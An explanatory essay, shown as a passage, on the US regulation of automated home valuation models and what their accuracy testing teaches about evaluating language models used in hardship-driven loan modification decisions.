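# What AI evaluation can learn from the regulation of automated home valuation models

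## How automated home valuation works and how it came to be regulated

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that estimates the value of a home from data, without an appraiser's judgment. American lenders use AVMs when they decide whether to grant a mortgage or change its terms. So do Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities. Since 1 October 2025, a federal regulation called the AVM rule has required lenders and issuers of mortgage securities to keep controls over these models, covering accuracy, data manipulation, conflicts of interest, random testing and discrimination.

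The rule matters outside housing because people who evaluate AI have few settled methods for testing systems that help decide who gets a loan, a home or a job. People who work in home valuation have long dealt with a narrower problem of the same kind. Many of the homes they value eventually sell, and the sale price shows how far off the estimate was, a check that most such decisions lack.

### Why a lender needs a value

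A mortgage is a loan with a home as collateral. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can force a sale and recover the debt from the proceeds, so the lender's possible loss depends on what the home would fetch. Lenders express this as the loan-to-value ratio, the loan amount divided by the home's value. For a loan of $320,000 on a home worth $400,000:

320,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.80, or 80%

Suppose a lender makes a $320,000 loan on a home valued at $400,000. The loan-to-value ratio is 80%, so the home could lose a fifth of its value before the debt exceeded the collateral. If the home is really worth $360,000, the ratio is 89% and the home could lose only about 11%. On a conventional American loan with a ratio above 80%, the borrower also usually has to buy private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the lender's loss. An estimate that is too high can therefore leave the lender with too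 little collateral and no insurance. If the estimate is too low, the borrower may have to pay for insurance or a higher interest rate, or may be refused the loan.

### Appraisals, collateral evaluations and waivers

Traditionally, the value comes from an appraisal, a licensed or certified appraiser's opinion of what the home is worth. Appraisers work under a professional code, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice. They may consult an AVM, but they must reach a conclusion they can support independently of it, according to *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the Federal Register document that contains the AVM rule and its preamble.

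For smaller loans, banking regulations allow a bank to use a collateral evaluation, a simpler estimate of value, instead of an appraisal. The limit for loans on homes with one to four units is $400,000, so the $320,000 loan above would qualify. The person who prepares the evaluation does not need an appraiser's credential, and the professional code does not apply. Collateral evaluations also rely on AVMs far more than appraisals do.

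In August 2026 the American Bankers Association and two other trade groups asked regulators to raise that threshold to $625,000 and index it every year, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). They also want banks to be able to use automated tools for the primary review of collateral without asking their regulator first. Appraisers have resisted a broad increase. In a coalition letter, the Appraisal Institute, a professional body for appraisers, asks for empirical evidence that fewer appraisals would not create unacceptable risks for lenders and consumers. Both bankers and appraisers have a commercial stake in the answer, but the request is fair because each increase exempts more loans from a process in which a credentialed person must defend the valuation.

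Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can grant an appraisal waiver, which means they accept a stated value or contract price without an appraisal. The lender submits the loan file to the company's automated underwriting system. The file contains the lender's estimate of the home's value for a refinancing, or the contract price for a purchase. The company checks that figure with its own models, which may include an AVM, and offers the waiver if the figure meets its risk thresholds. Checking a figure supplied by someone else is easier than producing one, but it is also easier to get wrong in one direction, because the lender and the borrower usually both want the loan to go through. In March 2023 Fannie Mae began to replace the term "appraisal waiver" with "value acceptance", explaining that it wanted to stop "implying that an appraisal is a default requirement".

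An AVM is a tool used in each of these procedures. The AVM rule applies when an AVM supports a collateral evaluation or a waiver, but it does not cover appraisers' own use of AVMs.

### From sales records to an estimate

An AVM starts with records of past sales. The company that builds the model adds what it knows about each property, such as floor area, number of bathrooms, year of construction and location, mostly from tax assessors' files, deeds and property listings. It then removes sales that are poor evidence of market value, such as a transfer between parents and children at a token price. This leaves a large table with one row per sale, from which the model estimates how prices vary with the features.

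The simplest way to do this is a hedonic regression, which treats the price of a home as the combined price of its features. The usual version works with the natural logarithm of the price and makes it a weighted sum:

ln(price) = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The modeller uses a computer to find the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual log prices across all past sales. Suppose the computer finds the weights below for one city (the numbers are invented), and that the home being valued has 1,800 square feet, two bathrooms and a garage, is 30 years old and is in a district called Riverside.

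| Feature | This home | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 11.90 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 1,800 | 0.0004 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Age (years) | 30 | −0.003 | −0.09 |
| Garage (1 if yes) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Riverside district (1 if yes) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | 12.90 |

The predicted log price is 12.90, and e raised to the power 12.90 is about 400,300, so the estimate is roughly $400,000. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the price, each feature changes the estimate by a percentage. If the model summed dollar amounts instead, a feature would add the same amount to a cottage as to a mansion. An otherwise identical home without a garage would be valued about 7% lower. The Riverside weight of 0.20 raises the estimate by 22%, because e raised to the power 0.20 is 1.22. That weight covers everything buyers pay for in the district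 that the table does not list separately, such as its schools and reputation.

Most AVMs also produce a confidence score, which indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be. In the regression, the spread of past errors gives a rough version of this score. If the typical error is 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, about two in three homes with this estimate will sell for between $362,000 and $442,000. For the $320,000 loan, that range puts the loan-to-value ratio anywhere from 72% to 88%, so it could be above or below the 80% line. A lender who sees only the central figure would not know this. A good model gives a narrower range for a home on a street of near-identical houses with twenty recent sales than for a converted barn. But the vendors that build AVMs and sell the estimates to lenders have no common scale for these scores, and some commenters on the AVM rule asked for one.

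A repeat-sales model instead adjusts a home's earlier sale price for the change in the local market since then. It measures that change with an index built from the price changes of homes that have sold at least twice, and it ignores the homes' features. If the Riverside home sold for $310,000 in 2019 and the index has since risen from 100 to 129, the estimate is 310,000 × 1.29, or $399,900. The advantage is that the earlier price already reflects anything constant about the home, including features that no database records. But the method can't value a home without an earlier sale, and it goes wrong if the owner has since added a floor or let the roof rot.

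Like the regression, machine-learning models predict price from a home's features, but they don't assume that each feature has one fixed weight. Many use decision trees, which split the sales into smaller and smaller groups by questions such as "more than 1,500 square feet?" and predict from the prices in the final group. A common technique adds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Such a model can add a lot for a second bathroom in a four-bedroom house and almost nothing for a third in a small apartment, whereas the regression adds 5% for a bathroom everywhere unless the modeller writes in an exception. But a machine-learning model has no short table of weights for a lender or an examiner to read, so anyone checking it has to rely much more on testing its outputs.

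Lenders don't have to use one model for all homes. One commenter told the agencies that lenders could readily buy platforms that run several AVMs under "cascading rule sets", which compare the predictions of different models and rank them. But no combination of AVMs can inspect the inside of a home, so if the records omit a flooded basement, every valuation based on those records will omit it too.

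### From guidance to a rule

The legal history begins with the financial crisis of 2008. The official commission of inquiry found that mortgage originators had relaxed their standards because they could sell the loans on. As long as they could sell a typical mortgage, the commission wrote, "they didn't care about its quality". The agencies behind the AVM rule quote this passage to explain why the rule covers companies that issue mortgage securities as well as lenders. Lenders have a reason to supply inflated home values if the buyers of their loans accept them.

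Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 1473(q) of the act added section 1125 to the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which required regulators to write quality control standards for AVMs. In December 2010, the bank and credit union regulators issued the Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines, with an appendix on how to select, use and validate AVMs. The guidelines were supervisory advice, and the regulation that Congress had ordered took much longer.

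Six agencies eventually wrote the rule together: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). They published their proposal, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2023), in the Federal Register in June 2023 and received about 50 comments from lenders, appraisers, AVM developers, trade associations and advocacy groups. The agencies adopted the final rule in August 2024, largely as proposed, and gave the industry until 1 October 2025 to comply, fifteen years after the statute.

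Both the statute and the rule define an AVM by its use, as "any computerized model" that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers use to determine the value of a consumer's principal dwelling as collateral. The definition applies regardless of the model's technique or quality. Zillow's Zestimate, which millions of Americans see next to home listings, is an automated valuation in the ordinary sense, but the rule does not cover it because consumers use it and lenders do not. Zillow told the agencies in a 2023 letter, reported by RISMedia, that it does not allow lenders to base credit decisions on the Zestimate. Published cost guides for manufactured homes are a less clear case. Lenders who finance these homes use the guides to value them, and asked the agencies to exempt the guides. The agencies declined to rule on any particular product and left lenders to ask whether the product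 is automated, whether it is a model, and whether its purpose is to estimate the value of a principal dwelling that secures a mortgage.

Lenders and issuers within the rule's scope must have quality control standards that meet five requirements:

1. The standards must ensure "a high level of confidence" in the model's estimates.
2. They must protect the data against manipulation.
3. They must "seek to avoid" conflicts of interest.
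4. They must provide for random sample testing and reviews.
5. They must be designed for compliance with the nondiscrimination laws that apply to the lender.

The proposed regulation would have required lenders to "avoid" conflicts of interest, while the statute's wording is "seek to avoid". After two commenters pointed out the difference, the agencies restored the weaker wording and explained that they had dropped it by accident.

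Congress wrote all the requirements except nondiscrimination. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) points out that the other four match the statute's criteria and that the rule departs very little from the statute. The agencies added nondiscrimination under a clause of section 1125 that lets them account for any other factor they consider appropriate. Several commenters called the addition redundant because existing law already forbade discrimination in mortgage lending, with or without an AVM. The agencies replied that a separate requirement would oblige lenders to set up controls specifically for this risk.

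### Principles instead of numbers

The rule requires a lender to adopt and maintain "policies, practices, procedures, and control systems". Control systems are the functions (such as audits, risk review and quality assurance) and information systems that an institution uses to measure performance and make decisions about risk. Each institution sets its own controls according to its size, its complexity and the risk of its transactions. The rule sets no numerical standard for what share of estimates must fall within 10% of the sale price, how many valuations a random sample must contain, how often a lender must draw one, or how large a difference between racial groups would call for action.

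Most commenters supported this flexible approach. Several argued that modelling techniques were changing too fast for fixed tests. One said that methods for removing discriminatory bias from models were still developing, so a rule that named a current method might discourage lenders from adopting a better one. The agencies agreed. They wrote in the Federal Register that a more prescriptive rule "would become unmanageable over time", that institutions of different sizes needed different controls, and that flexibility would hold down the cost of compliance. They added that the statute did not require prescriptive standards and that existing guidance supplied much of the detail.

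A minority disagreed, for different reasons. One commenter thought flexibility would do little for community banks, which may prefer clear, simple instructions to a duty they have to interpret themselves. Another argued that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large, and asked the agencies to turn the 2010 guidelines into binding rules. Two proposed that lenders report and test in a standard way but design their own procedures around the results. There was also a request for standard confidence scores and basic statistics on how recent, near and similar the sales behind an estimate were.

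The agencies replied to calls for uniformity that it could interfere with appropriate current and future uses of AVMs. This is a persuasive argument against a single pass mark, since a lender making a small home equity loan can tolerate errors that would be reckless at a loan-to-value ratio of 95%. It is much less persuasive against the blended proposal, because a common way of reporting errors would still let each lender decide how much error to accept. It would also let examiners and competing vendors compare models. A 10% error means the same thing at a small bank as at a large one, even though the small bank may need a simpler testing programme.

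The agencies' argument also relied on guidance outside the rule, part of which has since been replaced. The preamble cited 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from wrong or misused models, and said it offered "comprehensive" suggestions for assessing and monitoring that risk. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC issued a replacement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new version still covers validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors. But the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The older guidance was not a regulation either, but a small lender looking for the detail missing from the AVM rule now finds less of it, and with less supervisory force, than the agencies described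 in 2024. The 2010 guidelines remain, though the bankers asked in their August 2026 letter for a revision to match the new approach.

A March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the agencies to consider wider use of alternative valuation models and "artificial intelligence valuation tools", and fewer appraisals for low-risk loans. It does not amend the AVM rule, so each lender still decides how accurate its models must be. If the agencies act on the order, more lending will rely on these models.

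### The hardship case

An AVM is built only to value homes, whereas a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and was not built for any particular decision. Organisations increasingly want to use general-purpose models in consequential decisions, meaning those with a large effect on a person's credit, housing, work, health or legal position. The company that builds the model is the developer, and the organisation that uses it to make or inform a decision is the deployer. In home valuation, the vendor is the developer and the lender is the deployer, but unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, the vendor knows what its product is for.

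In an invented example, the hardship case, a lender receives files from borrowers who have fallen behind on their mortgages. A file typically holds a letter about a lost job or an illness, some pay slips, bank statements and perhaps a hospital bill. A language model reads each file and recommends whether to modify the loan, such as by lowering the interest rate or spreading the payments over more years, and an employee accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the lender also uses an AVM to value the home for the same decision, the AVM rule applies to the AVM, because the rule treats a loan modification as a credit decision. The rule does not apply to the language model, which does not value homes, and the OCC and its partners expressly left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies, because it forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit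 transaction. But if the language model wrongly recommends a refusal, no later sale price will reveal the error, and once the lender has turned the borrower down, nobody can observe whether that borrower would have kept up the lower payments.

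## How accuracy is measured when the sale price arrives later

The first of the AVM rule's five requirements is "a high level of confidence" in a model's estimates. The rule sets no numerical standard, so each lender has to choose a measure of error, a passing level, and a benchmark to compare the estimates against. The benchmark is the hardest choice because the sale price, the obvious candidate, arrives months or years after the estimate and only for homes that sell. By the time a home sells, its published asking price may also have become one of the model's inputs.

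### The usual measures

The basic measure is the percentage error, which is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. A positive error means the model overvalued the home. Suppose a lender asks a vendor to value six homes, the model returns a value for five, and those five later sell.

| Sale price | Estimate | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $218,000 | +9% |
| $250,000 | $240,000 | −4% |
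| $300,000 | $303,000 | +1% |
| $400,000 | $352,000 | −12% |
| $500,000 | $510,000 | +2% |

The median absolute error ignores the plus and minus signs and takes the middle value. In order of size the errors are 1%, 2%, 4%, 9% and 12%, so the median is 4%. The mean signed error keeps the signs and takes the average:

(9 − 4 + 1 − 12 + 2) ÷ 5 = −0.8%

This measure shows whether a model tends to overvalue or undervalue homes overall. Here it shows little bias, but only because a large overvaluation and a larger undervaluation nearly cancel out. The within-10% rate is 80%, since four of the five estimates fall within 10% of the price. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a glossary from an AVM vendor, lists this rate under the industry abbreviations P10 and PPE10.

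The hit rate is the share of homes for which the model returns a value, in this case five out of six, or 83%. If it isn't reported, a vendor can make the other figures look better by withholding doubtful estimates. Suppose the vendor had also withheld the estimate for the $400,000 home because its confidence score was low. The median absolute error would fall to 3% and the within-10% rate would rise to 100%, although the model would be no better. Only the hit rate, which would fall to 67%, would reveal the change. Withholding doubtful estimates is often sensible, because the lender can order an appraisal instead. Zillow, for example, has data on more than 124 million American homes but publishes estimates for 116 million. But a lender choosing between two vendors needs to run both models on the same homes and count how many each model fails to value.

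The last common measure, the forecast standard deviation (FSD), is a prediction about error. The five errors above have a standard deviation of about 7.8%. If a vendor attaches an FSD of 8% to each new estimate, and errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of those estimates should have errors smaller than 8%. A lender can check that claim, but would need the vendor to explain what a confidence score of "82 out of 100" means before checking it.

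Overvaluations expose the lender to losses and undervaluations cost the borrower, but none of these measures shows which party an error affects. A lender concerned about its own losses should therefore count large overvaluations separately, and someone concerned about borrowers should do the same for large undervaluations.

### Checking the confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if errors turn out as large as the score predicts. To test this, a lender collects estimates made before the homes went on sale, waits for the sales, and sorts the estimates into groups by their stated FSD. In each group, about 68% of the errors should be smaller than the FSD. AVMetrics, a firm that tests AVMs, told the FHFA that it evaluates valuations in batches of this kind. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

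| Stated FSD | Homes sold | Errors smaller than the FSD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 690 | 69% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |
| 20% | 400 | 196 | 49% |

The scores are well calibrated in the first two groups but not in the third, where a share of 49% implies a real standard deviation nearer 30% than 20%. A lender who pooled all 2,400 homes would get 65% and might conclude that the scores were fine. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. A vendor could give every home the same FSD and be right on average, but the score wouldn't show that a converted barn is harder to value than an ordinary house.

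Miscalibration matters because lenders set loan limits by these scores. PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026) covered 11 of the 20 largest mortgage lenders in the United Kingdom. These lenders used an AVM for 23% of new loans to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022, and for 43% of remortgages. A lender typically excludes unusual properties, then sets a maximum loan-to-value ratio based on the confidence level or FSD and the chance that the debt will exceed the home's value. For a $360,000 loan on a home estimated at $400,000, that chance is roughly 2% if the FSD is 5%, 16% if it is 10% and 31% if it is 20%.

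A confidence score that is accurate across a country can still be wrong for a particular district. One way to produce a range is conformal prediction, in which the modeller sets aside some past sales, measures the model's errors on them, and finds the size that 90% of those errors stay below. A range extending that far above and below each new estimate should contain about 90% of sale prices, provided the new homes resemble the ones set aside. Homes in different places often differ, and *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard method gave ranges that were too wide in some areas and too narrow in others. Giving more weight to errors from nearby sales made the ranges more reliable across areas. A lender therefore has to test confidence scores area by area, which matters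 for racial bias as well as for losses.

### When the model has the asking price

An asking price is an excellent predictor of a sale price, because a seller and an agent who know the home have chosen it. If a home listed at $410,000 sells for $400,000, a program that merely repeated the asking price would be only 2.5% off without having valued anything. Many AVMs use listing data, and the effect on their published accuracy is large. Zillow's own national figures for July 2025 compare homes on the market with homes off it:

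| | On the market | Off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 83.95% | 38.69% |
| Within 10% | 95.39% | 62.71% |
| Within 20% | 98.83% | 83.20% |
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |

Zillow explains that listings provide "valuable signals about the home's eventual sale price". The gap between the error rates for listed and unlisted homes had not narrowed a year later. The estate agent Firks, in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, quotes Zillow's August 2026 figures as 1.78% for listed homes and 7.20% for unlisted ones.

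Part of the gap reflects better information about the home, such as a new kitchen that no tax record mentions. But that information doesn't help a lender with a refinancing, a home equity loan or a loan modification, where the home usually isn't listed. According to Zillow, fewer than 2% of the homes it values are on the market. A home purchase does involve an asking price, but the lender wants the AVM to check the price the buyer has agreed to pay. An AVM that relies heavily on the asking price will tend to confirm that price even when it is too high.

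The remedy is to freeze the estimate before the home goes on sale and compare it with the eventual price. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* recommends this method. HouseCanary has a product to promote, but its reasoning is sound. The test takes more work because the tester has to store estimates for many homes without knowing which will sell.

This kind of contamination also affects tests of general-purpose AI, where a high score may reflect memory if the questions appeared in the model's training data. In the hardship case, the leak is more likely to be in the file itself. An old file may contain an employee's note that the bank intends to refuse, or a letter to the borrower written after the decision. A language model that relied on either would match past decisions almost perfectly but perform much worse on new files. So the bank needs the equivalent of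 a pre-listing estimate, with every test file cut off before anyone formed a view.

### Homes without a usable price

Even the off-market figures come only from homes that eventually sold, and those homes aren't a random sample. Fortune (2025) describes a market that was frozen for much of three years because high interest rates discouraged owners from giving up low-rate mortgages. Overvaluation itself also removes some homes from the test. If an owner believes an estimate that is 15% too high, asks for that amount, finds no buyer and withdraws the home, nobody records the error.

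Sales after foreclosure, the lender's worst case, are missing too. Zillow leaves foreclosure resales out of its model because they are usually at a substantial discount. That makes sense for estimating what a home would fetch in a normal sale, but a lender can have a well-tested estimate of market value and still not know what it would recover after a foreclosure.

Where sales are scarce, testers can compare AVMs with appraisals, but appraisals made for a purchase are a poor benchmark because the appraiser usually knows the contract price and a lower figure can endanger the sale. HouseCanary, which sells AVMs and so has an interest in the result, cites a study in which appraisers who didn't know the contract price were no more accurate than high-quality AVMs, while those who did know it anchored strongly to it. Shui and Murthy, two government researchers at the FHFA, also describe this pattern.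 They compared appraisals ordered through appraisal management companies, which act as intermediaries between lenders and appraisers, with other appraisals. The first group was more likely to confirm the contract price, although the average overvaluation was similar in both. An AVM's agreement with a purchase appraisal may therefore show only that its estimate is close to the contract price.

Refinancing appraisals avoid this problem because a refinancing has no sales contract. Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* adds that most vendors can't see these appraisals and so can't build them into a model. It also notes that they are available in states where sale prices are hard to obtain. The drawback is that the model is then tested against an appraiser's opinion instead of a sale price.

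Some researchers think an opinion is the better benchmark anyway. *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark*, a 2026 study from the University of Auckland, treats a sale price as the sum of two parts:

sale price = expected value given what anyone could know beforehand + effect of this particular buyer

Buyers differ in urgency, finances and skill at bargaining, and no model can account for who the buyer will be. *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark* (2026) analyses 10,825 Auckland home sales from 2024, using a language model to infer each buyer's gender from their name. The gap between AVM estimates and sale prices varied with the buyers' gender, but the gap between the same estimates and the city council's valuations did not.

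This supports the claim that even a perfect AVM would have a median error above zero. It is weaker support for replacing prices with valuations, because the council's valuers and the AVM work from much the same information and can make the same mistake, which comparing them would not reveal. A lender who sells a home after a default also receives what a particular buyer pays, rather than the valuation. Sale prices have a deeper flaw as a benchmark where discrimination has depressed them, because an accurate model will then reproduce the depressed value.

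### Who publishes the test results

Most of the accuracy figures published in 2025 and 2026 come from the companies that sell the models. In May 2026 the data company ATTOM (2026) announced a rebuilt AVM with a 2.9% median error "across 98 million U.S. properties". Most of those properties can't have sold recently, so the error must have been measured on a much smaller number of sales. The 2.9% figure is comparable with Zillow's 7% only if ATTOM's model made the tested estimates without listing data.

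Martin (2026), in *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy*, reports a larger vendor study from Australia, in which the property data company Cotality analysed about 1.17 million lending records over two years. Its AVM came within 10% of a valuer's full inspection in 77% of cases. Full inspections of the same home by different firms agreed within 10% in 78% of cases, which shows how much agreement a reader can reasonably expect from any method. Agreement fell for expensive homes. Between $1.5 million and $2 million, the AVM's within-10% rate was 64%, against 73% for full inspections. But the benchmark throughout is another valuation, so the study measures whether the AVM can stand in for a valuer, and both could be wrong about the price.

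Independent work is harder to find. The Auckland study is independent of the AVM's vendor, but its purpose was to examine the benchmark, not to rank models. *3.6 Crunch Time*, a thread on an appraisers' forum, reproduces an account of a 2024 test of five AVM providers by the AEI Housing Center, a research group in Washington. The test reportedly measured how far each model's estimate jumped once a listing or sale price became available, and the providers differed more on this than on any other criterion. This evidence is second-hand, but the test is a good one because it measures contamination directly. Commenters on the AVM rule asked for an independent body to test models. The agencies agreed in the Federal Register that one could be beneficial, but they didn't set one up or require lenders to use one.

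### Zillow Offers

The best-known failure in automated home buying shows why a lender can't rely on average accuracy alone. Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, relying heavily on Zillow's own models to set prices. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. Zillow's published median error for off-market homes was around 7% at the time, about the same as today.

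Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. An ordinary AVM estimates what a home is worth now, but Zillow Offers had to predict what it would sell for months later, after repairs and a search for a buyer. Suppose a company correctly values a home at $400,000, pays that amount and expects prices to rise by 3% before the resale. If prices fall by 2%, the company receives $392,000 instead of $412,000. These forecasting errors don't average out across homes, because a change in the market affects every home the company holds at the same time.

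Adverse selection is a separate problem and can cause losses even in a flat market. Owners know things about their homes that a model doesn't, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the company makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Half the offers are $380,000 and half are $420,000, so the mean signed error is zero and every estimate is within 5%. If 5 owners accept the low offer and 15 accept the high one, the company buys 20 homes and overpays by $10,000 on average:

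(15 × $20,000 − 5 × $20,000) ÷ 20 = $10,000

An analyst with the company's records could separate the two effects. The analyst would first use a local price index to adjust each resale price back to the purchase date, which would remove the effect of market movement. Any remaining overpayment would come from the valuations and the owners' choices. The analyst could then look at homes whose owners had refused an offer and sold elsewhere. If the model had overvalued the homes the company bought but not these, adverse selection would be the likely cause. Zillow didn't publish such a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how much each effect contributed.

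A mortgage lender has less exposure, because it doesn't buy the home and the borrower's equity absorbs the first part of any loss. But owners still choose whether to borrow, and when a lender bases home equity loans on an AVM, the owners of overvalued homes can borrow the most. The lender should therefore measure accuracy on the homes it lends against, as well as on all the homes the model can value.

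### When the decision hides the outcome

In housing, a tester can wait for more sales, but in the hardship case the lender's own decision limits what it can ever observe. A re-default occurs when a borrower falls behind again after a loan modification, so the lender can see this outcome only for borrowers whose loans it modified. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the language model reads 1,000 files and recommends modifying 400 of the loans, and the lender follows every recommendation. Two years later, 100 of the 400 borrowers, or 25%, have re-defaulted. The lender doesn't know how many of the 600 borrowers it refused would have kept up the lower payments. If it had modified all 1,000 loans, the re-default rate could have been anywhere from 10%, if all 600 had kept up, to 70%, if none had.

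Credit scoring has the same problem, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain why a lender can't fix it by testing on the loans it has. The accepted applicants are the ones an earlier model considered least risky, so a test on them overestimates how well a new model will do on everyone who applies. Giving extra weight to the accepted applicants who most resemble the rejected ones helps a little, but it can't account for the kinds of applicant who appear only among the rejected. The correction also fails when staff overrule the model for reasons that aren't in the data. In the hardship case this would happen often, for example when an employee has spoken to the borrower on the phone.

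Even complete data on re-default would not show whether the model gives good advice. A borrower who would recover without help and one who would recover only with lower payments both have a low risk of re-default after a modification, but only the second needs it. For this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that evaluators should study how predictions change decisions and outcomes, and they point to systems that predicted well but failed to help anyone. Most of this difficulty doesn't arise with an AVM, because it estimates a number that exists whether or not the lender makes the loan.

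### Substitutes for the missing outcome

A lender can ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in medicine, with 2,497 patients who had been in a coma after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another event such as organ failure had intervened, so nobody could know whether the patient would have woken up. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and chose one of seven ranges for the chance of recovery. Prediction models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the others. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

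The researchers don't treat the experts' answers as the truth, and a lender shouldn't either. When experts disagree about a borrower whom the lender refused, no later event will show who was right, and when they agree, they may share a mistake. Studies of language models in lending still often rely on expert judgment. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested five small, older models on 8,400 financial reports for small business loans and measured how far human reviewers agreed about the quality of the decisions. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check 11 real corporate loan applications at Erste Bank in Austria against the bank's lending policy. The model flagged 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and found others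 that staff had missed. It also raised false alarms, but their rate is unknown because an expert reviewed only selected findings. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can apply written rules, but it can't show whether the rules pick out the right borrowers.

Past decisions cost less to use as a benchmark than a new panel, but they are a worse benchmark. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested language models that decided applications with three earlier cases in view. When the researchers changed only the recorded results of those cases from refusal to approval, approvals rose in every model and every set of policies. For one model, Luna, the increase ranged from 8 to 52 percentage points across nine public policies. The effect remained large when a model reasoned before answering. A lender that supplies its old hardship decisions as examples and then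 checks whether the language model agrees with them may be measuring little more than imitation.

Random approvals give much better evidence. The lender randomly selects some borrowers it would have refused and modifies their loans anyway. Suppose it does this for 60 of the 600 refusals, and 27 re-default. The other 33, or 55%, keep up their payments, which suggests that about 330 of the 600 would do so with modified loans, give or take 80 because the sample is small. The 540 borrowers the lender still refuses serve as a comparison group. If 20% of them recover on their own, the modifications raise the recovery rate by about 35 percentage points.

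Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly approved loans from a consumer lender, something they note very few earlier studies had. They used it to check methods that don't need random approvals. Guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants to train a better model brought only modest gains. It was more useful to improve the evaluation by combining the accepted loans with prior estimates of how the rejected applicants would have behaved. When they used that evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%. However, a lender that has never approved anyone outside its usual criteria has little to base those prior estimates on.

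Random approvals are likely to lose the lender money, since it expects many of these loans to fail. They can also be called unfair, because two borrowers with the same hardship would get different answers by chance. That seems tolerable when the lottery only adds approvals. But to learn how many of the 400 approved borrowers would have recovered without help, the lender would have to refuse some of them at random, and a family might lose its home because of the test.

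A third option is to wait for outcomes. Some refused borrowers catch up on their payments, some sell, and others go through foreclosure. These records are real and cost little to collect, but they don't show what would have happened with a modification. They also take years to accumulate, and by then the developer may have replaced the language model several times. An AVM vendor also updates its model, but it can test the new version on last year's homes, whose sale prices are already known.

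Real outcomes are worth using where they exist, because a model can reason fluently and still predict poorly. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested language models against LightGBM, a standard program built on decision trees, at predicting loan defaults. LightGBM was more accurate than the language models, which had received no training examples, and the language models' explanations didn't always match the factors that had driven their predictions. Newer models may do better, but a lender would have to run the same comparison to find out. A language model might also be used to fill in missing outcomes. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) explores this by asking GPT-3.5, an old model, how loans would have performed at other interest rates. The paper first compares the model's predictions of actual loan outcomes with those of conventional machine-learning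 programs, since a model that can't predict real outcomes gives no reason to trust it on hypothetical ones. But even an excellent score on the real outcomes would not prove that its answers about the unobserved ones were right.

An evaluator can detect one kind of error without knowing the outcome. If a model gives different answers to two files that contain the same facts, at least one answer is wrong. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its decision on a $3,064 loan request when researchers changed only the quality of the English. Across 2,191 comparisons, better English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the language in only 1% of cases. A lender could run this test on hardship letters before using the model on any borrower, although a model that refused everyone would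 also pass.

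## Random sample testing and reviews

The full text of the fourth requirement is "require random sample testing and reviews". The agencies didn't define a review, and they left each lender to decide who draws the sample, whether it comes from the lender's own loans or from all local sales, how often to draw it, how many homes it contains and what result counts as a failure. A lender could claim to meet the requirement by testing 50 homes once a year or 50,000 every quarter. AVMetrics (2023), which sells AVM testing, predicted in its comment on the proposed rule that many lenders would "do the absolute minimum" to check their models for discrimination, because no regulator had yet called any method inadequate. Lenders have the same incentive to do the minimum in random testing.

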